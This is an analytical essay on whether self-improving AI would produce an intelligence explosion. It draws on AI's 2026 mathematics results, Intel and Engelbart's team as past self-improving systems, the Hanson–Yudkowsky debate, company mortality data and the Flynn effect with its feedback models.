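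These causes would affect an AI researcher differently if people could copy it with its knowledge intact:

- Using up the easy discoveries would slow it as much as it slows people, and so would the rising cost of experiments.
- The burden of knowledge would mostly disappear. Someone has to train the first copy, but the next million start with everything it knows. They would still have to keep up with new results, and would lack laboratory skills that nobody has written down.
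- Bad institutions might matter much less, because copies can exchange information quickly and don't compete for jobs. But a million copies with the same training might also have the same blind spots and repeat one another's work. Bloom and colleagues mention duplication as a reason why doubling the number of researchers in a single year may not double the number of new ideas.

Bloom and colleagues did not try to estimate how much of the 41-fold decline each cause explains, but the split matters a great deal. If nearly all of it comes from easy discoveries running out, AIs doing research will face the same difficulty that people did. If the burden of knowledge explains a large part, AIs should be able to make many discoveries that people could have made long ago with the tools of the time.

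### Mathematics in 2026

AI's results in mathematics in the second half of 2026 offer a test of this. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and records when mathematicians or machines resolved them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were resolved in the six months before December 2026, more than in all of 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four. The pace was about 70 times the earlier average. The 32 include the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with the company's AI, Claude.

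An older estimate makes the jump look just as large. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (2020) collected conjectures from Wikipedia and found that a notable one had about an even chance of being settled within 100 years. At that rate, about 7 of 100 open problems would be settled in a decade.

Counts like these have weaknesses. A list of problems that mathematicians still talk about may leave out some that were solved decades ago. It can also be hard to say when a problem is solved. Simons Foundation's *Solved, Unsolved and Unsolvable* (2026) explains that many of the 23 problems David Hilbert set in 1900 are settled in one setting and open in another. Recorded dates can mislead too. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on a list from the mathematician Paul Erdős changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, but that people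 had solved some of them years earlier. These weaknesses could not plausibly account for a factor of 70.

AI has done more than refute conjectures with single counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 had a similar share. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372. OpenAI described 63% of these results as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. Each took about three hours of ordinary computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the proofs and repaired 14.

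The mathematician Roman Sauer gives a hint about the cause in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Sauer's favorite technique replaces a curved space with an object from a different branch of mathematics. OpenAI's model used it, along with two recent papers that build on it, to solve two problems that Sauer thought "could not be farther apart". Few people know enough about both problems and the technique to connect them, so this is what we would expect if the burden of knowledge had been holding mathematicians back. We would also expect it if there were simply too few mathematicians, since a model that costs a few hundred dollars per problem can work through thousands of them in depth. Either way, many important results were within reach of existing ideas, and progress was limited by how much thinking went into them.

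That counts against Chollet's view that adding better brains would not change the pace. It isn't yet an explosion, because the jump came from outside mathematics. Companies used more chips, data and money to build better AI, then applied it to mathematics. For the process to sustain itself, the new theorems would have to help make better AI or better mathematicians. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's results in October. One was a faster method for the Fourier transform, a calculation that engineers use constantly, but the gain was too small for Aaronson to expect anyone to use it soon. He did expect practical uses to follow once people understood the ideas or left that work to AI.

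AI can also use up the easy discoveries. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) warned in September that people are now mining good open problems like a non-renewable resource. Anyone can invent endless problems, such as finding a very distant digit of pi, but very few teach anything. At the pace of late 2026, the other 68 problems on djbinder's list would last about 13 months, so the rate of solutions has to fall soon, even if the AI keeps improving. New problems may replace them, since solving one of Hilbert's problems has sometimes raised the same question in another setting. Nobody knows whether good problems will appear as fast as AI can solve them.

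### Sciences that need a laboratory

Mathematics is close to the best case for a researcher that only thinks. Its open problems are precisely stated, and the work needs no materials or equipment beyond a computer. A computer can also check every step of a proof written in a language such as Lean. According to Leech and colleagues, 42% of OpenAI's results came with a complete proof of this kind. An AI can therefore try thousands of ideas and throw out the bad ones without waiting for anyone.

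It is harder to tell how much AI has sped up discovery outside mathematics. Even in mathematics, *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) calls solving problems from old lists a crude measure. It also notes that submissions of new papers doubled in some areas in less than a year, though submission counts don't measure the value of the work.

Laboratory researchers have to wait for cells to grow and for patients to live long enough to show whether a treatment works. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, including six years of trials in patients. An AI that did all the other work instantly would make the process only about 1.7 times as fast. Better predictions could help more by sparing companies trials that would fail, and the chain that led from X-rays to AlphaFold shows that computing can replace some experiments. But AlphaFold was trained on structures that crystallographers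 had spent half a century measuring, and nobody has collected comparable data for most questions in biology.

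## Companies and teams that improve themselves

Most laboratories belong to organizations, which can improve themselves by hiring better people, buying faster computers and rewriting their procedures. Ramez Naam, the software engineer whose Intel example appeared earlier, argues that large companies are therefore already the kind of self-improving, superhuman intelligence that Good imagined, and that none of them has undergone an intelligence explosion.

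### Naam's argument

In a 2010 essay that Vinding quotes at length, Naam argued that greater-than-human intelligences already exist, since thousands of people with software and online archives can design a modern processor and no one person can. Intel is one such intelligence, and it uses its own chips to design better ones. Yet Intel and Google both grew more slowly, in percentage terms, as they got bigger. Naam attributes this to negative feedback, which slows a process down as it grows and sets in alongside positive feedback.

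Naam returned to the subject in 2014, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, where he guessed that Intel used "probably millions of CPU cores" to design its chips. (EnterpriseTech's *Inside Intel's 610K Core EDA System* (2013) gives 610,000 in its title.) Despite that computing power, each doubling took about as long as the last. Naam also expected the first AI smarter than any single person to be much less capable than the tens of thousands of people who had built it and its hardware. He thought it might get good job offers rather than take over the world.

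In *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, the futurist George Dvorsky objected that the worry is that intelligence could become very high in a short time, and that nobody expects it to become infinite. His co-author Naam answered that companies already work for their own growth and haven't had a fast takeoff.

Intel's annual reports broadly support him on growth:

| Period | Intel's yearly revenue, start to end | Average growth per year |
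|---|---|---|
| 1980–1990 | $0.9 billion to $3.9 billion | 16% |
| 1990–2000 | $3.9 billion to $33.7 billion | 24% |
| 2000–2010 | $33.7 billion to $43.6 billion | 3% |
| 2010–2020 | $43.6 billion to $77.9 billion | 6% |
| 2020–2024 | $77.9 billion to $53.1 billion | −9% |

Google fits less well. Its growth fell from 118% in 2004 to 9% in 2009, just before Naam wrote, but then averaged about 19% a year until 2024.

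Revenue is a poor measure of a company's ability, though. Chips kept getting denser between 2000 and 2010, while Intel's sales barely grew. Intel also sold its best tool, the processor, to everyone, so engineers at rival firms could use it to design their own chips. Better processors therefore helped the whole industry design the next ones, and Intel kept only part of the benefit.

### Why Naam expects diminishing returns

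Naam gives a mathematical reason as well. Suppose the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, and a team with an ability of 1 can build an AI with an ability of 2. That AI can do twice as much design work as the team in the same time, but twice the work makes the result only √2 times as intelligent. In general, a designer with ability x builds a successor with ability 2√x:

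1 → 2 → 2.83 → 3.36 → 3.67 → … → 4

The second AI is 41% better than the first, and the third is 19% better than the second. Ability approaches 4, because 2√4 is 4, so the first AI's successors never exceed twice its ability. Measured in doublings, each improvement is half as large as the one before, so the gain is 0.5.

The ceiling depends on every generation having the same time and computing power and starting again from nothing. Suppose instead that each AI builds on earlier work. Intelligence I is then the square root of all the effort E spent so far, and effort accumulates at a rate equal to I:

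dI/dt = (1 / 2√E) × dE/dt = (1 / 2√E) × √E = ½

Under Naam's square law, intelligence grows linearly with no ceiling, which still isn't an explosion. But the law amounts to assuming that returns to research effort, r, are 0.5. The result depends on this assumption, since r was about 0.3 for research across the whole US economy and about 5 for research on chips.

Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, objects that Naam holds resources fixed, although a capable AI could obtain more computers. Gwern also points out that hard problems rarely need perfect answers. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities is hard in the same way as macro placement, yet by 2007 programmers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities at most 0.05% longer than the shortest possible. Naam's own examples of stubborn problems include protein folding, on which AlphaFold later made great progress without solving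 the physics exactly.

### Engelbart's team

Intel's loop was a by-product of selling chips, but Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California, set out to build one.

Engelbart (1962) proposed using computers to make people better at solving complex problems, and recommended helping programmers first. It is easy to test whether a program works, and the researchers would be "developing better tools for a class to which they themselves belong", so every good tool would speed up work on the next. He imagined a worker who spent five minutes of every hour with a program that reviewed how he had been working, and who often changed his plans as a result.

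Engelbart had enough money at first. He later wrote that ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began twelve years of continuous funding in 1963. His team built the oN-Line System, or NLS, and used it every day. Andy van Dam, another pioneer of linked documents, recalled in the Doug Engelbart Institute's *Historic Firsts* that the team "had built tools to build tools".

On 9 December 1968, Engelbart demonstrated NLS to more than 1,000 computer professionals in San Francisco. They saw a mouse, links between documents, on-screen editing, shared files and live video calls, most of them for the first time. According to the Computer History Museum, NLS had nearly all the core features of the Web, along with e-mail and word processing. The team had only about 30 people in 1969, according to *Chronicle of the Death of a Laboratory* (Bardini and Friedewald, 2002).

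After that, the project fell apart. Engelbart had volunteered to run the information center for the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and hoped its users would adopt NLS. Many found it hard to learn and slow over the connections of the time, and chose simpler programs. In 1970 and 1971, some of the main builders of NLS left for Xerox's new research center, PARC. People joked bitterly that Engelbart's laboratory was a training program for PARC. In 1972 he divided the remaining staff into four groups and made them attend discussions for at least two hours a week. According to Bardini and Friedewald, this set off a crisis. SRI sold the project in 1977.

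PARC benefited more from the newcomers than from their tools. It tried and failed to build its own version of NLS, but the newcomers' ideas helped shape the personal computer.

### The UberTool debate

In 2008 Robin Hanson used this history to question the idea of a sudden takeoff. He had imagined a company called UberTool, which keeps using its tools to improve those same tools until it can more or less take over the world. On the blog Overcoming Bias, he wrote that Engelbart had come closer to carrying out this plan than anyone else he knew of. Engelbart had chosen the most powerful invention of the century, knew in detail what its tools would look like, and had a skilled team for years.

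The team never came close to taking over anything. In *Friendly Teams*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that useful tools need thousands of small improvements as well as big ideas, and that the small improvements usually come from a large community of builders and users. He concludes that a few more big ideas, or even a look at modern software, would not have helped the team much. He asks why anyone should expect a small team of AI minds to do better.

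Yudkowsky replied, also on Overcoming Bias, that Engelbart's tools were "insufficiently recursive", for two reasons. One is that they helped with the wrong part of the work. Suppose Engelbart expected easier editing to make people 20% more productive, but struggling with the typewriter was only a tenth as much of the work as he thought. The real improvement would then be 2%. The rest of the work is having good ideas, which depends on parts of the brain that a mouse doesn't improve.

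The other reason is that a small team develops very little of the technology it uses. If it creates 1% of its own progress and gets the rest from outside, a 50% improvement in its methods speeds up its progress by only 0.5%. The two losses multiply, so a tool that seems to improve the team's methods by 20% but actually improves them by 2% would speed up its progress by 2% of 1%, or 0.02%, and the gain is far below one.

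A commenter answered that Engelbart, or at least his technology, had succeeded after all. In the commenter's view, computers, the internet and Google together are the UberTool, and civilization as a whole is taking off, much as Tyler argues. Yudkowsky agreed that humanity is growing explosively compared with other species, but wanted to keep the word "explosion" for something very fast compared with us. Another commenter complained that such an explosion would always be about a dozen doublings away for anyone taking part in it, like the end of a rainbow. The reply was that this is true, but people might not be the ones taking part.

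I. J. Good's argument requires an improver that can pull ahead of everyone else's efforts or replace them, and there is no example of one in the history of computing. Hanson and Yudkowsky largely agree that Engelbart's team could not do this because most of the progress it depended on took place elsewhere. They disagree about whether AI would be in the same position. The team's history can't settle that, and even the size of the team's own gain is unknown, since nobody measured how much faster it built tools in 1969 than in 1963.

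### How companies grow and die

Engelbart's laboratory is a single case, but economists have records of millions of companies. In *Who Creates Jobs?* (2013), John Haltiwanger and colleagues found that small American companies grow faster than large ones mainly because they tend to be younger. Among companies of the same age, size makes little systematic difference to growth. Naam remarked that larger usually means slower, but "older" would be more accurate than "larger".

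Young companies also fail often. About 40% of the jobs that new companies create are gone within five years because the companies have closed.

*The Mortality of Companies* (2015), by Madeleine Daepp and colleagues, covers more than 25,000 companies that traded publicly in North America between 1950 and 2009. Half of any group disappeared from the records in about ten and a half years, whatever their industry. Age made no difference either, so a company that had been listed for forty years was as likely to disappear in the next year as one listed for five.

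With that half-life, about 6% of companies disappear each year, and fewer than 40 out of 1,000 are left after fifty years. If companies became steadily better at improving themselves, old ones should be less likely to disappear than young ones, and they aren't. But a company can disappear without failing. Mergers and takeovers removed many more than bankruptcy did, and a company's knowledge can survive inside its buyer.

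Luís Bettencourt and colleagues (2007) compared cities in several countries and found that many of a city's outputs grow faster than its population. In the paper's American figures, a city with twice as many people has about 9% higher wages and about 21% more patents per person. By contrast, the physicist Geoffrey West, who helped research both cities and companies, reports in *Scale* (2017) that a company with twice as many employees has about 7% lower sales per employee.

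The cities' advantage comes partly from skilled people moving to them, and probably also from the fact that nobody has to run a city as a single project. When Engelbart's staff left for PARC, a few miles away, his laboratory lost what they knew, but the region kept it.

### Why many minds add up poorly

Communication takes more work as an organization grows. A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 5 people form 10 pairs, 50 people form 1,225, and 100,000 people form about five billion. Fred Brooks, who had managed the writing of a huge operating system at IBM, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later, because the newcomers need training and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed.

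Large companies avoid most of those conversations by having managers. If each manager supervises eight people, a company of 100,000 needs about six levels. An engineer's discovery may then have to pass through several people who understand it less well before it reaches anyone who can act on it. Groups can be slow to decide small things too. Yudkowsky mentions that 43 people argued for more than a year about the shutdown menu of Microsoft's Windows Vista, which came to a couple of hundred lines of code.

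Kasparov's 1999 game against the World, which Yudkowsky cited as evidence of how badly human brains combine, also shows what people can achieve by thinking together. More than 50,000 people took part on a Microsoft website, with a day to vote on each move. Irina Krush, a fifteen-year-old who was one of their four young expert advisers, found a new idea on the tenth move that made the game unusually complicated, and she organized much of the analysis afterwards. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had never put so much effort into a game.

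Later computer analysis found that the World still had a draw available about ten moves before the end. A few moves after the World's decisive mistake, one of Krush's recommendations reached the website too late for most voters to see, and they chose a different move.

The 50,000 players lost to one person, but almost any of them would have lost much sooner alone. Together they played far better than their average member and probably better than Krush, though not as well as the best single player. This is also only one game, and Kasparov could read much of the World's discussion during it.

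Employees also take their know-how with them when they leave a company. Robert Noyce and Gordon Moore, for example, left the chipmaker Fairchild in 1968 to start Intel.

The practices that make a company productive are surprisingly hard to copy. The economist Chad Syverson found that within a typical American manufacturing industry, a factory near the top for productivity makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as one near the bottom. Some of that gap exists because managers don't know about better methods. In an experiment published in 2013, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues gave Indian textile factories free advice on routine methods that competitors abroad had used for decades, such as recording breakdowns and tracking stock. Productivity rose by 17% in the first year.

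Intel took this problem so seriously that it adopted a policy called "Copy Exactly!". Once a manufacturing process worked in one factory, the others had to copy that factory's equipment, suppliers and even plumbing, because nobody could be sure which details mattered.

### A company of copies

Companies provide one important piece of evidence for the skeptic. They combine thousands of minds with enormous computing power and can reorganize themselves, yet their growth does not keep accelerating. Anyone who expects an explosion merely because an intelligent system can work on itself has to explain why companies such as Intel have not had one.

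Proponents answer that a company can't change the minds it is made of. It can't copy its best engineer, make her think ten times faster, or correct a bad habit in every employee overnight. Hertling (2014), in *The Singularity Is Still Closer Than It Appears*, makes the point about copying in reply to Naam. Perhaps only a few hundred or a few thousand people are very strong chess players, but anyone can run the best chess program, so millions of computers can play at that level. Hertling imagines a first human-level AI that needs 10,000 computers. As computers improve, it would need 100 after ten years and one after twenty, so 10,000 of the newer computers could run 10,000 copies.

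That was too cautious about the timing. Training a modern AI model takes far more computing power than running one copy, so a developer can run a great many copies as soon as training ends.

Copying an AI model would remove several limits on human companies besides the need to train newcomers. A better method could reach every copy at once, whereas Intel needed a strict policy to do this across its factories. Copies also would not leave for a rival and take half the team's knowledge with them. But leaks could be worse, because a thief who copied the model's files would get nearly everything it had learned, far more than one departing engineer takes.

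Communication would be easier but would still use resources, since 10,000 copies form about 50 million pairs and reading each message takes computing power. The copies would need some division of labor, and probably something like managers. Adding copies would also be a poor substitute for adding ability. If 50,000 copies of one average chess player had voted on moves against Kasparov, they would have played much like that one player, because they would have had no stronger player like Krush to suggest better moves.

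Testing would remain slow as well. Hertling agrees with Naam that an AI could not remake itself within days. In Hertling's example, an AI has 1,000 ideas for improving itself, and each takes ten hours of training and two hours of tests. Trying them one after another takes 12,000 hours, or about 1.4 years. More computers would allow the AI to test several ideas at once, but copies of it working as researchers would need computers too, leaving fewer for experiments.

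The company would also still buy most of what it uses, including chips and electricity. As long as other firms supply these at their own pace, Yudkowsky's objection to Engelbart's team applies to a team of AIs too. The objection would weaken only as AI took over the suppliers' work.

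## Rising intelligence scores and longer schooling

Whole populations may have improved their own minds over the twentieth century, which a company can't do with the minds of its employees. Average intelligence test scores rose in many countries while children stayed in school longer. If the scores measure real ability, people improved along with their tools, and history contains at least one feedback loop in which the people making the improvements also became more capable.

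In his 2021 essay, Ted Chiang used human intelligence to cast doubt on such loops. He imagined a person with an IQ of 300 who can work out how to raise someone else's IQ from 300 to 350. An intelligence explosion needs step after step of this kind, and Chiang doubted that intelligence works that way. *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter* quotes this passage and objects that 50 points is an unfairly large step, since fifty steps of one point would also lead to 350. As with the self-optimizing compiler, that works only if the improvements don't shrink from one step to the next.

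An IQ of 300 is hard to interpret. Test designers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, at 15 points, so about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. A score of 300 would be more than 13 standard deviations above average, and there is nobody at that level to compare with. The only evidence about people raising one another's scores comes from much lower on the scale.

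### A century of rising scores

In the 1980s the political scientist James Flynn documented a steady rise in intelligence test scores, now known as the Flynn effect. Test designers had accidentally hidden it by resetting the average to 100 with each new edition. The rise shows up when the same people take an old edition and a new one. Flynn (1999) recalls that Americans who scored 100 against a newer sample scored 108 against a sample from 1947, a gain of 8 points in 25 years.

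Psychologists distinguish fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, from crystallized intelligence, the use of knowledge such as vocabulary. The gains per decade below are meta-analytic estimates given in *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence*, and the totals come from *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)*.

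| Type of score | Gain per decade | Total gain, 1909–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Full-scale IQ | About 3 points | About 30 points |
| Fluid | 3 to 4 points | About 35 points |
| Crystallized | About 2 points | About 25 points |

Some countries gained much faster. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* mentions averages of 7 or 8 points a decade.

Thirty points is two standard deviations. An average person of 2013 would have scored about 130 by the standards of 1909, higher than 98% of people at the time. An average person of 1909 would score about 70 today, near the level at which psychologists start to consider diagnosing intellectual disability. Hardly anyone believes that half the adults of 1909 were intellectually disabled, so the scores must partly reflect something narrower than intelligence in the everyday sense.

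IQ points only record how people rank against one another, so a steady rise in points doesn't show that ability grew linearly. The same is true of a steady rise in Elo ratings in chess.

Around the end of the century, the rise slowed in many places and reversed in some. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* cites one review that found falling scores in seven European countries and a later synthesis that found them in thirteen countries across four continents. The German study found that students' fluid intelligence scores fell between 2012 and 2022.

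One worrying explanation was that less able parents were having more children, so inherited ability had been declining all along, while better food and schools hid the decline until their benefits ran out. The economists Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg tested this in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018), using the conscription test scores of Norwegian men born between 1962 and 1991. Scores rose among men born up to 1975 and fell among those born later.

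The test compares brothers because a genetic decline would appear between families but not within them, since younger brothers don't get worse genes than older ones. In *Norwegian IQ scores are falling* (2019), Bratsberg and Rogeberg explain that a simple comparison of brothers showed both the rise and the fall, though the fall was much smaller than between families. They then corrected for three complications: brothers of high scorers tend to score closer to the average, the disadvantage of being born later can change over time, and more men in the later years had no score, often men whose brothers scored low. After these corrections, the trends within and between families matched completely. This is strong evidence that something in the environment caused both the rise and the fall, at least among Norwegian men, but it doesn't identify the cause.

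Part of the fall may not be a loss of ability. In Norway, scores fell most in arithmetic and vocabulary, and *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries*, a 2026 review, reports that researchers have blamed digital calculators and outdated word lists. The review also describes a recent study of Norwegian recruits that points to changes in how the test works from one generation to the next. The same doubt applies to the earlier gains, since people can become more familiar with the kind of puzzle on a test.

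### What a year of school adds

People with higher scores stay in school longer, so a simple comparison can't show whether school raised their scores. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined 142 estimates covering more than 600,000 people, all from studies that tried to get round this problem in one of three ways:

- **School-entry dates.** Two children born a few days apart, on either side of the cut-off date, start school a year apart. When they take a test at nearly the same age, one has had a year more schooling. These studies put the gain at 5.23 points.
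- **Changes in the law.** When a government raises the leaving age, researchers can compare pupils just before and just after the change. These studies give 2.06 points for each extra year.
- **Earlier test scores.** Researchers compare people who had the same score as children but then spent different lengths of time in education. These studies give 1.20 points for each extra year.

A Norwegian reform had one of the larger measured effects on intelligence scores among changes to schooling laws. Between 1955 and 1972, Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, in some areas long before others. According to *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, researchers who compared the areas found that each extra year of schooling added 3.7 points to men's scores at age 19.

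The design that relies on earlier scores is the weakest. Suppose two children both score 110, but one had a bad day and would normally score 115. That child is more likely to go to university and will probably score higher later, whatever the university taught. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect of higher education* argues that the effect shrinks after allowing for such errors, and questions whether higher education raises scores at all.

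Longer schooling could still account for much of the Flynn effect. If children stay in school six years longer than their great-grandparents did, and each year adds two to four IQ points, the extra schooling would add 12 to 24 points. This estimate is on the high side because later years seem to add less than early ones.

### General ability or particular skills

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarize this pattern with a statistical quantity called *g*, for general cognitive ability, and some tests track it more closely than others. If *g* itself had risen, scores should have risen most on the tests that track it best. In most studies they didn't, so some psychologists call the Flynn effect "hollow."

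Giangrande, Womack and colleagues (2026), in *To g or Not to g?*, checked whether a rise in general intelligence, or *g*, explains rising test scores. They used records of 1,187 twins from Louisville, Kentucky, from three editions of the same children's test taken between 1957 and 1999. Total scores rose by about 3 points a decade, but gains on eight of the test's eleven parts differed from what the rise in *g* would predict. Arranging pictures into a story and a timed task of matching symbols each gained about 3 points a decade more than expected, and vocabulary gained about 3 points less. The exact figures are uncertain because the model used to estimate them, which treats ability as a single factor, fitted the data less well than a model of each score by itself.

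The dispute over schooling is similar. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found that schooling produced gains in every broad type of ability studied, and that the gains lasted throughout life. But schools mainly teach particular knowledge and skills, and *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* suggests that some of these, such as better strategies, could also help with reasoning tests. Gains on many tests could therefore come from many separate skills.

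Even so, "hollow" is too strong a word. Giangrande and colleagues point out that brain injuries and iodine deficiency also lower some scores more than *g* would predict, and nobody doubts that the harm is real. William Dickens, an economist who worked with Flynn, makes a similar point with a basketball analogy in *What is g?* (2007). He imagines that games become twice as long and players may not return after leaving the court. Players would train harder for endurance, so endurance would improve far more than shooting. The gains would not match the old pattern of general basketball ability, but people would be better at basketball, especially under the new rules.

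So the argument about self-improvement depends less on whether *g* rose than on whether the skills that improved are ones people use to make discoveries.

### A feedback loop in intelligence

Flynn discovered gains in IQ scores that seemed too large for better environments to explain. Studies of twins and adopted children suggested that genes explained about 75% of the differences in adult IQ, which left 25% for the environment. On the usual assumptions, improving someone's environment by one standard deviation then raises their score by half a standard deviation, or 7.5 points. Gains of 20 points in a generation had happened, but they would need an environment 2.7 standard deviations better, which fewer than one person in 200 had enjoyed a generation earlier.

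Dickens and Flynn offered a solution in *Heritability estimates versus large environmental effects* (2001). Their summary, Flynn and Dickens (2001), also uses basketball as an example. A child who is slightly taller and quicker than average enjoys the game more, plays more, gets better, makes the school team and gets professional coaching, so a small natural advantage becomes a large one. Twin studies count the whole difference as genetic, although practice and coaching produced most of it. In the same way, a child who is slightly better at schoolwork may read more, get into a faster class and find cleverer friends.

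Dickens (2008), in a talk also titled *What is g?*, reduces the model to two equations:

ability now = a × genes + b × environment now

environment now = c × ability in the last period + outside influences

An extra point of ability improves the next period's environment by c, which raises ability by k = b × c, the gain of the loop. Suppose k is 0.6 and an outside influence, such as a better school, directly adds 4 points in each period it lasts. The next table compares an influence that continues with one that stops after the first period.

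| Period | Points gained if the push continues | Points left if the push stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 7.8 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 9.2 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| Limit | 10 | 0 |

The loop turns 4 points into 10 and then stops adding anything, by the same rule that capped the compiler's speed.

Other people are part of the environment too, and Dickens and Flynn call their effect the social multiplier. When everyone gets the same push, friends, employers and parents all become more demanding. If a one-point rise in the average adds another 0.2 points to each person's score in the next period, the total gain goes from 0.6 to 0.8, and the same 4-point push raises scores by 20 points. One child in a special program would gain only 10 points, because the average would hardly move. Dickens and Flynn calculated that plausible changes in society could raise scores by 20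 points in a single generation this way.

With a total gain of 0.9 the limit would be 40 points, and at 1 there would be no limit. Dickens assumes values that keep the gain below one, and there is good evidence for that assumption. Preschool programs raise children's scores, but most of the benefit disappears within a few years of leaving. If the gain for one person were above one, a short program would set a child on a path of ever-faster improvement. (The lasting benefits of ordinary schooling can still fit the model, if more education leads to more demanding work that keeps up the push.)

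Genetic data give a rough estimate for one part of the loop. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* used inherited differences as a natural experiment and found that 3.6 more years of school raised intelligence by 0.57 standard deviations, or about 2.4 IQ points per year of school. Higher intelligence increased schooling by a similar amount. If both effects are 0.57, going once round the loop adds 0.57 × 0.57, or about 0.3, of any initial increase, and repeated rounds would bring the total to about 1.5 times that increase. This method can overstate both effects because parents shape their children's home life as well as passing on their genes.

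Because the gain is below one, scores keep rising only if something keeps pushing them up. Flynn and Dickens suggest better food, disease control and schooling up to about 1950, followed by smaller families and more demanding jobs and hobbies. Such influences can weaken, since a child who already eats well gains little from more food, and they can also reverse. In *A Response to Recent Critics of Dickens and Flynn (2001)*, Dickens (2009) notes that the multiplier doesn't determine the direction of change, so it would enlarge a harmful change as readily as a helpful one. The Norwegian reversal therefore fits the model easily but can't confirm it, because the model allows scores to move either way.

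Rowe and Rodgers (2002) objected to the model in *Expanding variance and the case of historical changes in IQ means*, arguing that if ability and environment had become more closely linked over the century, the gap between high and low scorers should have widened. Dickens and Flynn answered that the link hadn't strengthened much, so the model didn't imply a wider gap. Another critic noted that height and head size had increased along with IQ, which suggested a shared genetic cause. Dickens called this the critics' best argument but pointed out that Americans stopped growing taller around 1952 while their scores kept rising.

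### Smarter people and harder discoveries

Since the 1930s, average American intelligence scores have risen by more than 20 points, while research productivity has fallen steeply. If researchers became more able, the gain was not enough to keep discovery from getting harder. This has at least three possible explanations, which have very different implications for AI.

A better improver may not be enough. At the historical pace, research productivity halves about every 13 years, so it falls to a quarter in 26 years, or about one human generation. In that time, intelligence scores rose by about 8 points. To keep research productivity constant, those points would have had to make each researcher four times as productive, on top of whatever help they already gave. It would be very surprising if half a standard deviation could do that much. So the record shows that a small improvement in people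 was not enough, but it doesn't show what a large one would have done.

The gains may also have missed the abilities that research needs. Scientists draw heavily on vocabulary and mathematics, but after 1950 the gains on tests resembling schoolwork were small or absent in countries such as the United States and Britain. The large gains were in quick puzzles, which have little to do with working on one problem for five years. In Denmark and Norway, the gains were also largest among low scorers, who rarely become scientists. If that was typical, the average score could rise a lot without making the best researchers much better.

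The growth of science would also have diluted the gains. Suppose research at first takes only the top-scoring person in 1,000 and later takes the top ten. The minimum IQ for entry, measured against the average of the day, falls from 146 to 135. If the average has risen by 24 points in the meantime, the least able researcher scores only 13 points higher than before. Nobody picks scientists purely by IQ, but any expanding profession has to recruit more widely.

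Finally, the gains may have been too small and the cycle too slow. Good's loop requires each improved mind to improve the next, and with people that takes a generation, because a child needs about 25 years to become a researcher. A century allows four rounds of roughly 8 points each. Most of the improvement also wasn't deliberate. Doctors fought disease to keep children healthy and governments built schools for many reasons, but few of them were trying to produce people who would be better at raising intelligence. People also had to do all the work, since no machine could raise or teach the children.

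This last explanation needs the fewest assumptions, because the small gains and the long cycle are both documented. It doesn't rule out the others. If someone could raise scores by 50 points in a year, discoveries might still become harder even faster.

Norway's records could help distinguish between the explanations. Researchers could link the men's test scores to patents and scientific papers, then compare areas that lengthened schooling early with those that did so later. Everyone compared would face the same stock of undiscovered ideas at the same time. If two more years of school raised scores by about 7 points but left the number of inventions per person unchanged, the gains were probably not in the abilities that matter for invention. If inventions rose as well, the abilities were useful, and the problem was more likely that they had improved too little.

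To find out whether even a much better improver would be held back, researchers would need to compare scientists of very different ability who work on similar problems with equal equipment. If the most able scientists made only slightly more progress than the rest, the limit would lie in the problems or the laboratory. The mathematical results of 2026 suggest otherwise for at least one field, but researchers can't tell from them whether the progress came from better thinking or just more of it.

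Developers can produce a new AI model in a few months. Raising a new generation of people takes much longer, so studies of people can't test what happens when the cycle is that short.

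## The world economy over ten thousand years

In the October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Andrej Karpathy whether a million AI copies of Karpathy would set off an intelligence explosion. Karpathy thought they would, but called it "business as usual" because he thinks the explosion began long ago. People have been automating work for centuries, first with the machines of the Industrial Revolution and later with compilers, search engines and code editors, which help engineers build the next round of tools.

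Karpathy looked for the effects of inventions such as computers and the iPhone in the figures for economic output and couldn't find them. These inventions changed a great deal, but they spread so gradually that output stayed on the same exponential curve. He expected the same of AI. It would manage some tasks and fail at others, companies would adopt it bit by bit, and growth would stay at about 2% a year.

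Patel expected growth to rise. Most inventions make workers more productive, but an AI that can replace a person adds to the workforce, and Patel compared having billions of them to adding ten billion people to the planet. Hong Kong and Shenzhen, which had many capable people and little capital, grew by 10% a year or more for decades. They were catching up with technology that existed elsewhere, though, so they don't show that the whole world could grow that fast. Growth had jumped before, from about 0.2% a year to 2% in the Industrial Revolution, and Patel found another such jump very plausible.

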